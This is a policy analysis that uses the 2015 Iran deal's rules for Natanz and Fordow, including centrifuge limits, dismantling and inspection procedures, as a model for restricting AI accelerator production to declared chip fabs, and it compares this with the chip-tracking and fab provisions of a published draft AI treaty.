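# Natanz and Fordow as a model for limiting AI chip production to declared fabs

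## Uranium enrichment, AI chip fabs and the 2015 Iran deal

Governments might be able to restrict the manufacture of AI accelerators, the processors built for training and running large AI models, to a list of declared factories, or fabs. Iran agreed to a similar limit in 2015, when it promised to enrich uranium only at its Natanz plant. Declared fabs could make accelerators and would admit inspectors. Other fabs with equally advanced equipment could still make chips for phones and computers, but not accelerators. Iran accepted a comparable restriction on its second enrichment plant, Fordow, which was to stay open as a research centre with no uranium in it.

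The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (E3/EU+3 and Iran, 2015) set limits and inspections on Iran's nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. Iran concluded the deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, joined by the European Union. The deal is no longer in operation. The United States left in 2018, and the rest of the deal broke down in stages up to 2025.

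The 2015 Iran deal's negotiators wrote that its provisions "should not be considered as setting precedents for any other state". They had nuclear programmes in mind, not semiconductors. Applying the deal to chip production is an analogy, and how well it holds depends on how uranium enrichment and chip fabrication work.

### One machine for fuel and for bombs

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. About 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors use fuel containing a few per cent uranium-235. The deal capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67%, and weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (Iran Deal) Implementation and Provisions* (2016).

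A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, uranium hexafluoride, in a tall, thin rotor at very high speed. The slightly heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, concentrate near the wall, leaving the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas very little, so engineers pipe many together into a cascade, where each stage takes the enriched gas from the stage before it and returns the depleted gas. The cascades Iran kept at Fordow had 174 machines each.

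The centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for weapons. An operator may have to re-pipe the cascades or run the product through them again, but needs no new kind of equipment. Most of the work is done by the time the uranium is fit for a reactor. Natural uranium contains about 139 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235. At 3.67% enrichment, a level used for reactor fuel, there are about 26, and at 90% there is one other atom for every nine of uranium-235. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, and by the standard formula, reaching 3.67% takes about two-thirds of the units needed to reach 90%. Chin and Lincy (2017) estimate in *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* that a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium takes approximately 4,000 units in all.

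Natanz was the main plant. Chin and Lincy report that before the deal took effect, it had over 16,000 centrifuges in place and room for more than 50,000. Fordow held about 3,000, of which 700 were enriching uranium. It lies inside a mountain near Qom, and its existence became public only in 2009. Chin and Lincy describe it as fortified to withstand most airstrikes.

Why the smaller plant should have worried negotiators so much becomes clear from the idea of breakout. Arms controllers use the word for a dash from permitted activity to a forbidden capability, and they measure it by the time the dash would take. For uranium the usual yardstick is the time needed to enrich enough for one bomb, leaving aside the further job of building the weapon:

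breakout time = separative work still to do ÷ separative work the machines can do in a year

Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, does a little under one unit of separative work a year. Some 19,000 of them, about the number at the two plants before the deal, could enrich enough natural uranium for a bomb in just under three months. Five thousand would need nearly eleven months. Starting with a large enough stock of uranium already enriched to 3.67% cuts either time by about two-thirds, because that share of the work is already done. With such a stock, Fordow's 3,000 machines alone would need about six months. These figures are idealised, since real cascades break down and lose time. Inspectors can report a dash for a bomb, but other governments then have to stop it within the breakout time, by pressure or, as a last resort, by bombing. The main halls at Natanz are underground, but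 Fordow is much deeper and so harder to bomb, and a dash there might have succeeded even after inspectors reported it.

### How an AI accelerator is made

An accelerator starts as a design, stored as a very large data file. Nvidia holds about 70% of the AI chip market, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), while Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are investing in their own designs. Nvidia and Google own no leading-edge fabs, so they send their designs to a contract manufacturer, or foundry, which is nearly always the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

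The design then goes onto masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. A modern processor needs dozens of masks, and each set works for only one design. Large manufacturers make many of their own. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's finance chief said that 10% to 20% of a capital budget of $60 billion to $64 billion would go to advanced packaging, testing, mask making and other items.

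Wafer fabrication is the longest step, taking about three months. Machines lay down thin films on a 12-inch silicon disc, print a pattern through a mask, etch it, and repeat the cycle. The tools that run one such process make up a line. The industry names each generation of process by a length, such as "3-nanometre" or "2-nanometre", that no longer matches any particular feature of the chip. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The finished wafer holds dozens of usable accelerator dies, the rectangles of circuitry that become chips.

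Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share* puts TSMC's share of the contract chipmaking market at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 6% for Samsung and 5% for China's SMIC. Those figures cover both old and new processes. For advanced processes alone, the research group Epoch AI puts TSMC's share at about 90%. But Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre chips, a computer processor and a phone processor, to market before TSMC in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). A rule limited to TSMC's fabs would therefore leave out other production lines capable of making advanced chips.

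Most accelerators have stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the processor to feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make HBM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives their rounded market shares for the second quarter of 2026 as 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron.

Advanced packaging joins memory and processor into one unit. Virtually all high-end accelerators use TSMC's version, called CoWoS. Industry reports cited in Epoch AI's *Methodology* put its capacity at 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 65,000 to 75,000 a year earlier. Analysts differ on how hard TSMC would be to replace. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, see no alternative of comparable scale or yield. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), who write from inside the chip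 business in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, are less sure, because TSMC has outsourced its process to subcontractors such as ASE and Amkor before, and Google and Amazon have begun to use a rival method from Intel.

Technicians test the chips twice. They probe the dies while they are still on the wafer, to avoid packaging costly memory with a defective processor, and they test the finished package before it ships. TSMC does part of this testing itself, and specialist contractors do much of the rest, largely on machines from Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States.

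### Phone chips and accelerators on one line

The same production line can make phone processors or AI accelerators, which complicates a rule about fabs. TSMC's 3-nanometre family of processes makes the main chips for recent iPhones, Macs and phones with Qualcomm or MediaTek processors. Chiam and colleagues report that in 2026 it also makes Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3. The family has several variants, but the largest difference between products is the set of masks used in the lithography machines. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that AI orders kept these lines full in the second quarter of 2026, while stocks of chips for new iPhones were also building up.

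AI's share of advanced chip production is rising quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor dies in 2025. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These estimates are not directly comparable, since the later ones cover a single family of processes and include the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers, but the upward trend is clear. Capacity also moves between generations, as TSMC is converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre work.

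Chiam and colleagues also calculated how many more AI processors TSMC could make by switching wafers from phones. Phones were due to take 437,000 of its 3-nanometre wafers in 2026. Moving 5% of those to AI would give about 100,000 more Rubin processors or 300,000 more Google TPUs. Moving a quarter would give about 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPUs. They add that the extra processors would still need memory and packaging. This matters for arms control because those two steps are much more specific to AI than the fab is. The same four designers who took 12% of the dies in 2025 took over 90% of the HBM and of the advanced packaging.

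In the chip case, breakout would mean a leading-edge line that is allowed to operate but barred from making accelerators rushing to make them anyway. Breakout time would run from the line's last lawful phone chip to its completion of some forbidden number of accelerators. A bomb's worth of uranium is a fairly definite quantity, but no one has settled on the equivalent for chips. One candidate is the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), propose a draft treaty that would prohibit any larger concentration of chips outside monitored sites. A single diverted wafer could exceed that limit. They also write that frontier AI development takes thousands of chips, and a limit set at that level would give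 inspectors more to look for.

A country with an existing line could go from first wafer to finished AI accelerators in about five to seven months, but only if masks, memory and packaging capacity were ready. Fabrication takes about three months, and two Epoch AI models put the finished accelerator roughly 10 and 16 weeks after the finished wafer. Starting without a line would take much longer. TSMC says it takes more than five years to develop a leading-edge technology, build the capacity and reach volume production. A country with a line barred from making AI chips would already have done that work, much as Iran already had centrifuges in place at Fordow.

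Stockpiles also matter differently in the two cases. Enriching uranium to 3.67% takes most of the work needed to reach weapons-grade, so a lawful stockpile shortens a nuclear breakout. A phone chip can't be turned into an accelerator, so a stockpile of phone chips gives no head start. The stocks that would shorten a chip breakout are HBM, masks and unpackaged accelerator dies.

### Three ways to control production

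The rule modelled on Natanz would restrict AI chip production to declared fabs, while production lines barred from making AI chips could continue other work. The rule is an illustration based on the Iranian case, and no published proposal found so far uses Natanz or Fordow as its stated model for fabs. Koopmanschap and Barten categorised the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements. Six of the eight would track chip production, three would send inspectors into fabs and two would cap output. None of their categories covers a rule that restricts accelerator production to listed sites.

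A second school of thought would let any fab make accelerators as long as someone can track each one. Koopmanschap and Barten favour a version that tracks chips from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a controlled data centre. They think this is feasible because so few companies are involved at each step. In their view, controls should apply to the chips, and a fab's location matters only because tracking starts there.

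The strictest option is to close lines or stop production altogether. As a backstop, Koopmanschap and Barten adopt a rule from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues that any fab whose output cannot be tracked would have to halt. They argue that in the worst case governments could halt production of new chips everywhere, since only a handful of fabs, packaging plants and memory makers would have to stop.

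## What the deal required at Natanz and Fordow

The detailed rules for both plants are in the first of the deal's five annexes, which the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, published as *Annex I*. About a dozen of its 82 numbered paragraphs govern what Iran could do at which site. Most of these rules were to last 15 years, until January 2031. The term began on Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verified the deal, confirmed Iran's first steps and sanctions relief began.

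### Three kinds of site rule

Paragraph 72 contains the Natanz-only rule. It made the Natanz site "the sole location for all of Iran's uranium enrichment related activities", including research.

Under paragraph 31, Iran could install centrifuges and their supporting infrastructure only at the places and for the purposes named in the deal. Iran could enrich uranium in the main plant at Natanz and test centrifuges with uranium in a smaller pilot plant on the same site. It could run mechanical tests, without uranium, at the pilot plant or at the Tehran Research Centre. At Fordow it could use centrifuges to separate stable isotopes, which are non-radioactive forms of elements used in medicine and research. It could test and balance the centrifuges for the isotope work at workshops it had declared to the IAEA.

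Paragraph 45 applies only to Fordow. For 15 years, Iran was not to enrich uranium, conduct enrichment research or keep nuclear material there.

The overlap between these rules made a breach easier to prove. Under the Natanz-only rule alone, inspectors who found centrifuges in another building would have had to show that the machines were connected to enriching uranium. Paragraph 31 made installing them there a breach in itself. Paragraph 45 likewise made it a breach to have uranium at Fordow, even if none of it had been enriched there. In November 2019, when Iran was abandoning the deal's limits one by one, the IAEA (2019) verified such a breach when a cylinder of natural uranium hexafluoride arrived at Fordow from Natanz.

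Iran might also have got around a rule about Iranian sites by enriching uranium abroad or without centrifuges. Paragraph 73 required Iran to get advance approval for any enrichment work with another country from the Joint Commission, the committee of the deal's eight participants. Paragraph 81 restricted Iran to gas centrifuges for ten years, which ruled out lasers and several older methods.

A chip agreement could use all three kinds of rule. A sole-location rule would allow only declared fabs to make AI accelerators. An equipment rule would list every site allowed to have EUV machines and what each site could make with them. An EUV machine anywhere else would be a breach, whatever it was printing. A site ban would keep certain items, such as masks for accelerators, out of a barred production line.

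The site ban is the hardest of the three to apply to chip fabs. Fordow's permitted work used centrifuges but no uranium, so inspectors could treat any new uranium there as evidence of a breach. A line making phone chips uses the same blank silicon wafers as a line making AI accelerators, so inspectors would have to check the wafers for forbidden circuit patterns.

### Limits inside the permitted site

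The Natanz-only rule did not limit how much Iran could enrich, so other paragraphs of the deal set those limits. In February 2015, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2015), the main plant at Natanz had 15,420 IR-1 centrifuges and 1,008 of a newer model, the IR-2m. Iran was feeding uranium into 9,156 of the IR-1s. The deal let it keep 5,060 IR-1s in 30 cascades for ten years. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to that level, or the equivalent in other forms.

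Iran had 16,428 centrifuges in place at Natanz and could keep 5,060, so it had to remove 11,368. These and the centrifuges removed from Fordow went into Hall B, an empty production hall at the Natanz plant, under continuous IAEA monitoring.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal*, a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary from July 2015, objected that the spare centrifuges would be "only feet away" from where Iran would have to reinstall them. It granted that inspectors might detect the attempt, but argued that breakout would be much easier. Iran could take a machine out of storage only if it was replacing one that the IAEA had confirmed as failed. These checks would have exposed a mass reinstallation early, but could not have physically prevented it. Confining a technology to one site also gathers the spare machines and skilled staff there, which makes the site easier to watch but more useful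 to a government that decides to break out.

### Taking Fordow apart

Fordow had room for 16 cascades, eight in each of two wings. The IAEA counted 2,710 centrifuges there in February 2015. The usual figure of 3,000 is closer to the plant's design capacity of 2,976. Only four cascades, all in the same wing, had ever held uranium. Between December 2011 and January 2014 they produced 245.9 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched up to 20%. Iran then stopped enriching to that level under an interim agreement with the six powers.

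Paragraph 44 set the aim of turning the plant into a "nuclear, physics, and technology centre". Paragraphs 46 to 48 dealt with the cascades:

| Location | Cascades | Centrifuges left | What Iran had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wing | 8 | 0 | Strip out the machines and everything that served them |
| Second wing | 2 | 0 | Remove the machines and their pipework |
| Second wing | 2 | 348 | Modify for stable isotopes |
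| Second wing | 2 | 348 | Keep spinning without uranium, then leave idle |
| Second wing | 2 | 348 | Leave idle |
| Total | 16 | 1,044 | |

Fordow kept six cascades of 174 machines each, or 1,044 in total. Two cascades (348 machines) were for isotopes. The other four (696 machines) were to end up idle, and Iran could take parts from them as spares for the isotope work. If the count of 2,710 was still right when the work began, 1,666 machines left the site.

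Iran had to remove the centrifuges from the first wing, along with the pipes for uranium gas, the valves and gauges, the electronics that control the motors' speed, and the stations where technicians feed gas in and draw it off. It could remove the electrical cabling, control cabinets, vacuum pumps and the blocks on which the centrifuges stood later. Enriching uranium in that wing again would have required rebuilding it almost from scratch.

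The second wing kept far more of its infrastructure. The four cascades that would eventually sit idle lost only some connecting pipework, and in the Bipartisan Policy Center's reading, they were the same four that had previously enriched uranium. Two of them were to keep spinning until the isotope cascades were ready. The commentary says those two would continue to enrich uranium, but paragraph 45 forbade that, and they were to spin empty.

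The deal's main text is less precise than the annex on this point. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which endorsed the deal, reproduces that text, which says the two isotope cascades will spin and the other four will be idle. The inspectors followed the annex. The IAEA's Implementation Day report, *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), lists two of those four as spinning and two as idle. The difference mattered later because the isotope conversion was never finished, so the two spinning cascades were still spinning in November 2019. Iran connected the cylinder of uranium to prepare those two for use.

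### Why the pipework mattered

Iran had to disconnect the two isotope cascades from the main pipe that supplied uranium hexafluoride, the gas they would need to enrich uranium. It also had to move the cascades' own uranium pipework into monitored storage at Fordow, except for one line needed to keep the machines under vacuum. To use these cascades for uranium again, technicians would have had to refit the pipes, which would have meant breaking the IAEA's seals or working in front of its cameras.

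Iran removed what the annex calls "crossover tandem connections", the pipes that join one cascade to another, from the four other cascades. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Update Iran Nuclear Program*, these links had enabled enrichment to 20%. Iran had fed uranium enriched to as much as 5% into joined cascades and drawn off a product enriched to as much as 20%. Enriching uranium to 20% takes about nine-tenths of the separative work needed to reach weapons-grade, compared with two-thirds for 3.67%.

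Removing the links between cascades added a delay, but Iran could reconnect them. It had already stopped running the cascades interconnected during the interim agreement. By early 2021, the IAEA (2021) again described interconnected cascades at Fordow, for enrichment to 20%.

Cutting the number of centrifuges did more to lengthen breakout, the time needed to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. Starting from a large stock of uranium enriched to 3.67%, 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges would in theory need about 17 months, while 3,000 would need six. But the deal limited Iran's stock to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at 3.67%, which contains less than a third of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb. Starting from natural uranium, the 1,044 centrifuges would have needed more than four years.

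Sanctions relief depended on the dismantling, so Iran had a strong reason to do it quickly. The deal required Iran to end enrichment at Fordow, remove the nuclear material and take out the surplus centrifuges and pipework before Implementation Day. The IAEA confirmed each of these steps on 16 January 2016, about three months after the deal took effect. Iran had another year to remove the cabling, cabinets, pumps and mounting blocks. *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on Iran Concerning Centrifuge Removal* (2017) confirmed that Iran met this deadline with a day to spare.

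The steps that Iran had to complete before sanctions relief did not include paragraph 44, which covers the research centre. So Iran could receive the full benefit of converting Fordow once it had removed the forbidden capability, even if no new research had started.

### Isotopes only at Fordow

Under the deal, Iran could enrich uranium only at Natanz. Paragraph 50 allowed it to use centrifuges to produce stable isotopes only at Fordow, with no more than 348 machines.

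The deal allowed Iran to produce stable isotopes at only one site. Stable isotopes are no use in a bomb, but a centrifuge separates them in much the same way as it separates uranium, and a hall full of centrifuges looks much the same in either case. If Iran had been free to produce isotopes anywhere, it could have claimed that any centrifuge hall inspectors found was for isotope work.

The choice of machines probably helped too, because the two cascades that paragraph 46 reserved for isotopes had never held uranium. Any uranium that inspectors later found inside them would have been newly introduced.

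An equivalent agreement for chips would list the production lines barred from making AI chips as well as the declared fabs. Every line capable of making AI chips would then have a known location and a stated product, and nobody could excuse an unlisted line by calling it a phone-chip plant. The list would be much longer than Iran's, since making phone and computer chips is a far larger business than separating stable isotopes.

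### Inspections at Natanz and Fordow

Paragraph 51 had the IAEA set a baseline for the "uranium legacy" at Fordow, so that inspectors could later check that the site was free of uranium. Four cascades there had handled uranium for years, leaving residue in equipment and dust on surfaces. Without a baseline, Iran could have blamed any fresh trace on past work, or inspectors could have mistaken an old trace for a new breach.

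The same paragraph gave the IAEA regular access to Fordow, where enrichment was banned, for 15 years, daily if it asked, to monitor the isotope work and check for undeclared nuclear material and activities. Paragraph 71 gave inspectors equally frequent access to the relevant buildings at Natanz, where enrichment was allowed, including every part of the main and pilot plants. If governments applied this to chips, production lines barred from making AI chips would have to admit inspectors as often as declared fabs did.

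For monitoring between visits, Iran agreed to electronic seals that transmit their status to inspectors on the site and instruments that measure enrichment levels as the gas flows. It also agreed to raise the number of inspectors cleared to work in the country to between 130 and 150. In a second report titled *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, issued in February 2016, the IAEA found 1,044 centrifuges and no nuclear material at Fordow. It put the combined cost of monitoring the deal and carrying out the wider inspections Iran had also accepted at €9.2 million a year.

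### The 24-day procedure for other sites

Daily access covered places Iran had declared. Paragraphs 74 to 78 set out a slower procedure for suspected secret sites. The IAEA first had to tell Iran its concerns and ask for an explanation. If the answer did not satisfy the agency, it could request access, giving its reasons in writing. Iran could then propose another way to resolve the concerns.

From the request for access, the timetable was:

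- 14 days for Iran and the IAEA to reach an arrangement that settled the IAEA's concern;
- 7 days for the Joint Commission to consult and advise on what Iran must do, if they had failed;
- 3 days for Iran to do it.

Resolving a dispute over access could take 24 days. The Joint Commission could decide by consensus or by five votes out of eight, so the five Western members, counting the European Union, could outvote Iran, China and Russia if they stayed together. The IAEA had no vote. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) explained that the agency was not a party to the deal and inspected under its own legal authority, while the commission settled what Iran had to do if it refused access.

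Critics thought the procedure too slow. Owen Alterman, writing for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, contrasted it with earlier calls for inspections "anytime, anyplace". He also pointed out that the annex sets no time limit for the first round of questions and answers, and that the 24 days begin only after that round, with the request for access. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections* estimated that the whole process could take 24 to 54 days.

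The criticism is fair if the standard is immediate entry, but the deadline was an improvement on the usual rules. Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's standard agreement for wider inspections, the agency can ask to see a suspect site at 24 hours' notice, but if a government says it cannot provide access, there is no fixed date for settling the dispute. The Iran deal kept the protocol's procedures and added a deadline for resolving such disputes. The procedure covered any undeclared location, with no exemption for military sites, although requests for access could not be aimed at interfering with military activities.

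The deal also gave inspectors ways to detect a hidden plant before they knew where it was. For 25 years, they were to track all the uranium ore concentrate that Iran produced or bought. For 20 years, they were to count every rotor tube and bellows, the spinning parts of a centrifuge, and monitor the machines that make them. To supply a secret plant, Iran would have had to divert monitored uranium and centrifuge parts or obtain both from secret sources.

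### The research planned for Fordow

The plans for Fordow's new role take up one paragraph of a different annex, the EEAS's *Annex III*, on civil nuclear cooperation. The paragraph lists three fields: nuclear physics with particle accelerators, nuclear astrophysics, and stable isotope production. Iran was to ask the other parties and anyone else interested for specific proposals, then host an international workshop to review them. The goal was to have joint projects running "within a few years". Russia was to work with Iran to convert the two isotope cascades, on terms the two governments had yet to agree on.

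Iran had to tell the Joint Commission about each Fordow project in advance, but did not need its approval. It did need approval for other things, such as prototypes of new centrifuges. The lighter rule for Fordow projects made sense as long as inspectors could enter every day and no uranium was allowed on the site, since few physics experiments could then have hidden an enrichment programme.

The Security Council exempted the isotope conversion from its sanctions on nuclear supplies to Iran, so that foreign partners could provide equipment and training. But the annex sets no budget and names no partner for the physics work, and the parties committed only to "seek cooperation". The dismantling paragraphs, by comparison, list parts down to the valves and set firm deadlines.

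### A deal that sets no precedent

Under paragraph xi of the preamble, the deal sets no precedent for other states, for fundamental principles of international law, or for rights and obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. The Security Council repeated this in paragraph 27 of its resolution.

The clause prevents a country that has never enriched uranium from citing the deal as proof of a right to start, and the IAEA from citing it to demand daily access to enrichment plants in countries such as Brazil or Japan. The Bipartisan Policy Center doubted that the clause would work politically. It expected countries that had given up enrichment, such as the United Arab Emirates, to ask for what Iran had received. It also thought the clause was inconsistent with paragraph iv of the preamble, which promises that Iran's programme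 will in time be treated like that of any other treaty member without nuclear weapons.

The clause does not stop anyone from copying the deal's design. *The JCPOA and safeguards*, a 2018 article on the deal's legacy for nuclear inspections, reports that some experts and policymakers have considered using the deal's extra measures in other countries that worry them. Governments could likewise seek similar rules for chips, but they would have to negotiate them from scratch. Iran's past acceptance of comparable terms for its centrifuges does not oblige any government with a leading-edge fab to admit inspectors or stop making accelerators.

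## The case for making AI chips only at declared fabs

Much of the reasoning in published proposals supports a rule that only listed fabs may make AI accelerators, though the proposals do not call for one. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an early version of the draft treaty, guessed that about three factories made all the processor dies for AI chips. If that was right, inspectors could visit three sites and track everything that left. The guess is now too low, because TSMC has started making accelerators in Arizona and has opened 2-nanometre fabs at two more sites in Taiwan.

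### Why a short list would help inspectors

Every extra site needs more inspectors. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five people, allowing for shifts, weekends and leave. Two posts at each of five fabs would therefore need about 50 inspectors. Two posts at each of 15 fabs would need about 150, the most that Iran agreed to approve for its entire nuclear programme.

Scher and colleagues already apply this reasoning to data centres. Article V of their draft agreement forbids countries from spreading AI chips over so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible, and lets the inspectorate demand further consolidation. They add that concentrated chips are easier to monitor and, if a country breaks the agreement, easier to disable. The draft has no matching clause for fabs, though they say fabs matter for longer, because a chip is useful for only a few years and a fab can keep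 producing for many. A closed list of fabs would directly address their worry that a country might join, build up a chip industry under the agreement's protection and then withdraw.

A site rule would also make some violations easier to prove. An accelerator from an unlisted fab would be illegal whatever its buyer meant to do with it, so inspectors would only have to show where it was made. They could get some of that evidence from the chip itself. In 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei accelerator, the Ascend 910B, and found a die made by TSMC, which US export rules barred from supplying Huawei. TSMC had apparently made the die for another customer.

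A site rule alone would not have stopped the die in that case from reaching Huawei, because it came from a company whose fabs would be on any declared list. Governments would still need to track chips after they left the fab. It would also be hard to tell from a teardown which of two TSMC fabs made a chip if both ran the same process.

The third advantage of a short list is that inspectors could count the world's output:

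accelerator dies made = accelerator wafers finished × usable dies per wafer

At 40 usable dies per wafer, a fab that finishes 10,000 accelerator wafers a month makes 400,000 dies, enough for 200,000 of the two-die accelerators that Nvidia now sells. A 1% error in the wafer count could hide 2,000 accelerators a month, and frontier AI development takes thousands. Estimates based on a fab's capacity would therefore be too rough, and inspectors would have to account for individual wafers. Fabs already track each wafer for their own purposes, using an identification mark, and move wafers in sealed boxes of up to 25. A full box would hold enough dies for about 500 accelerators.

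Two other documents from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe the checks that such counting would need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using inspectors, cameras and employee interviews to confirm that a fab has its declared capacity and makes nothing unauthorised. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests checking that fabs make no more than a maximum number of chips or make only approved designs. All of these checks get easier with fewer sites, but neither document's list of measures includes a limit on where companies may make accelerators.

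### Article VI of the draft treaty

The published proposal closest to a declared-fab rule is Article VI of the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues. The full draft would ban AI training above a set scale and move nearly all AI chips into monitored data centres. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, each with a veto. An inspectorate called the Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring.

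Under Article VI, monitoring starts at fabrication and follows each new AI chip until someone installs it in a declared data centre. It covers the making of processors and high-bandwidth memory, then testing, packaging and assembly. It also covers plants "potentially producing" AI chips. That phrase would include a leading-edge line that makes only phone chips, so the draft already implies that inspectors will visit the kind of line a site rule would bar.

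Where tracking is not feasible, or nobody has set it up, AI chip production must halt until the inspectorate is satisfied. The halt applies only to AI chips, so a fab could go on making phone processors, much like a barred line. But the fab could return to making accelerators as soon as tracking was in place, whereas Fordow was to stay free of uranium for 15 years however well inspectors could monitor it.

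Article VI treats a repurposed fab more leniently than the Iran deal treated Fordow. The inspectorate would oversee the conversion and stop monitoring if it succeeded, whereas daily access to Fordow was to continue. Ending monitoring makes sense if the fab has lost its advanced tools, but much less sense if it has switched from accelerators to phone chips on the same line. Such a fab would still be "potentially producing" AI chips, and the draft does not settle whether the clause with that phrase or the one ending monitoring would prevail.

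Of the article's provisions, the equipment controls come closest to limiting where fabs can be. Transfers of AI chips between member countries would have a presumption of approval, but each transfer of equipment for making them would need the consensus of the Executive Council. Either the United States or China could therefore block a new fab that depended on imported equipment. But another paragraph lets member countries freely trade equipment for making advanced chips that are not AI chips, and at the leading edge the same machines make both. A country might argue that this paragraph allowed it to import an EUV machine for phone processors, an argument that a closed list of permitted production lines would remove.

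Finally, the Executive Council could limit the total number of AI chips made each year. The limit would allow for replacing old chips and modest growth in approved uses, while preventing a stockpile that would shorten a breakout. The draft gives no figure. The clause seems to be a late addition, since it is missing from *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The limit resembles the cap of 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz, but that cap applied to one site. A worldwide limit on chips would have to be divided among fabs, and the draft does not say how.

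### The precedents it cites

Scher and colleagues support Article VI with precedents from missile, nuclear and chemical arms control. They say a precedent makes it plausible that governments could adopt a measure but does not show that the measure would work.

The paper's main example of factory monitoring is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of designated missile plants for 13 years. They could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, went on assembling a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one. The treaty is therefore a better precedent for a barred line than the paper makes clear, because the plant kept working while inspectors checked that the missiles leaving it were not the banned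 kind. But a missile stage needs a very large vehicle, while a box of wafers would fit in the boot of a car.

For monitoring a whole supply chain, the paper cites IAEA safeguards, including the agency's guidelines for designing nuclear plants that are easy to inspect. For the controls on transfers, it cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the West's Cold War embargo on technology for the Communist bloc, and recent US export controls on chips.

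The Iran deal appears under Article XII, not among the precedents for Article VI. Article XII would authorise sabotage or military strikes as a last resort against a country developing superintelligence. There the paper mentions the deal's sanctions relief, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the airstrikes of June 2025. The paper names Fordow only as a target of the American strikes and does not mention Natanz. The earlier version on the book's website describes the deal in a footnote to the article on gathering chips into data centres. Neither version discusses the rule that confined enrichment to one site.

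### The Iranian rules rewritten for fabs

The rules below illustrate how negotiators might apply the 2015 deal to chips. List A contains the declared fabs, and List B contains the leading-edge lines barred from making accelerators.

| Rule in the Iran deal | Version for fabs | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment only at Natanz (paragraph 72) | Only List A fabs may make accelerator dies | Well, if the list also covers research fabs |
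| Centrifuges only at named places (paragraph 31) | Leading-edge tools only at sites on List A or B | Well for EUV machines, poorly for older tools |
| No uranium at Fordow (paragraph 45) | No accelerator masks, wafers or dies on List B lines | Only with a precise definition of an accelerator |
| Research and isotopes at Fordow (paragraphs 44 and 50) | List B lines may make phone and computer chips | Easily, but without Fordow's limit on quantity |
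| Daily access to both plants (paragraphs 51 and 71) | Inspectors may enter sites on both lists daily | Well in principle, at a high cost in staff and secrecy |

Enrichment took place in one plant, but making an AI accelerator takes several. The processor may come from Taiwan and the memory from South Korea, and a third site may join them. The simplest solution is to apply the sole-location rule to the processor die and put memory and packaging plants on separate lists. Research also needs attention, as it did at Natanz, because chipmakers develop new processes in research fabs that can make working chips. Those fabs would have to go on List A or stop making test accelerators.

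Negotiators never had to add a second site to the Natanz-only rule, but a list of declared fabs would need frequent changes. TSMC plans to start 3-nanometre production at a second Arizona fab in 2027, and someone would have to decide whether to add it to the list. If adding a fab required both the United States and China to agree, as equipment transfers do under the draft treaty, each could use its veto to hold back the other's industry.

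A closed list of permitted production lines works well for EUV machines, which are enormous and are installed and serviced by ASML's own engineers. But chipmakers can produce AI chips without EUV. China's SMIC makes them for Huawei on a 7-nanometre process, using older deep-ultraviolet machines and printing the finest layers in several passes. ASML and Nikon have sold hundreds of these older machines to fabs that make many kinds of chips.

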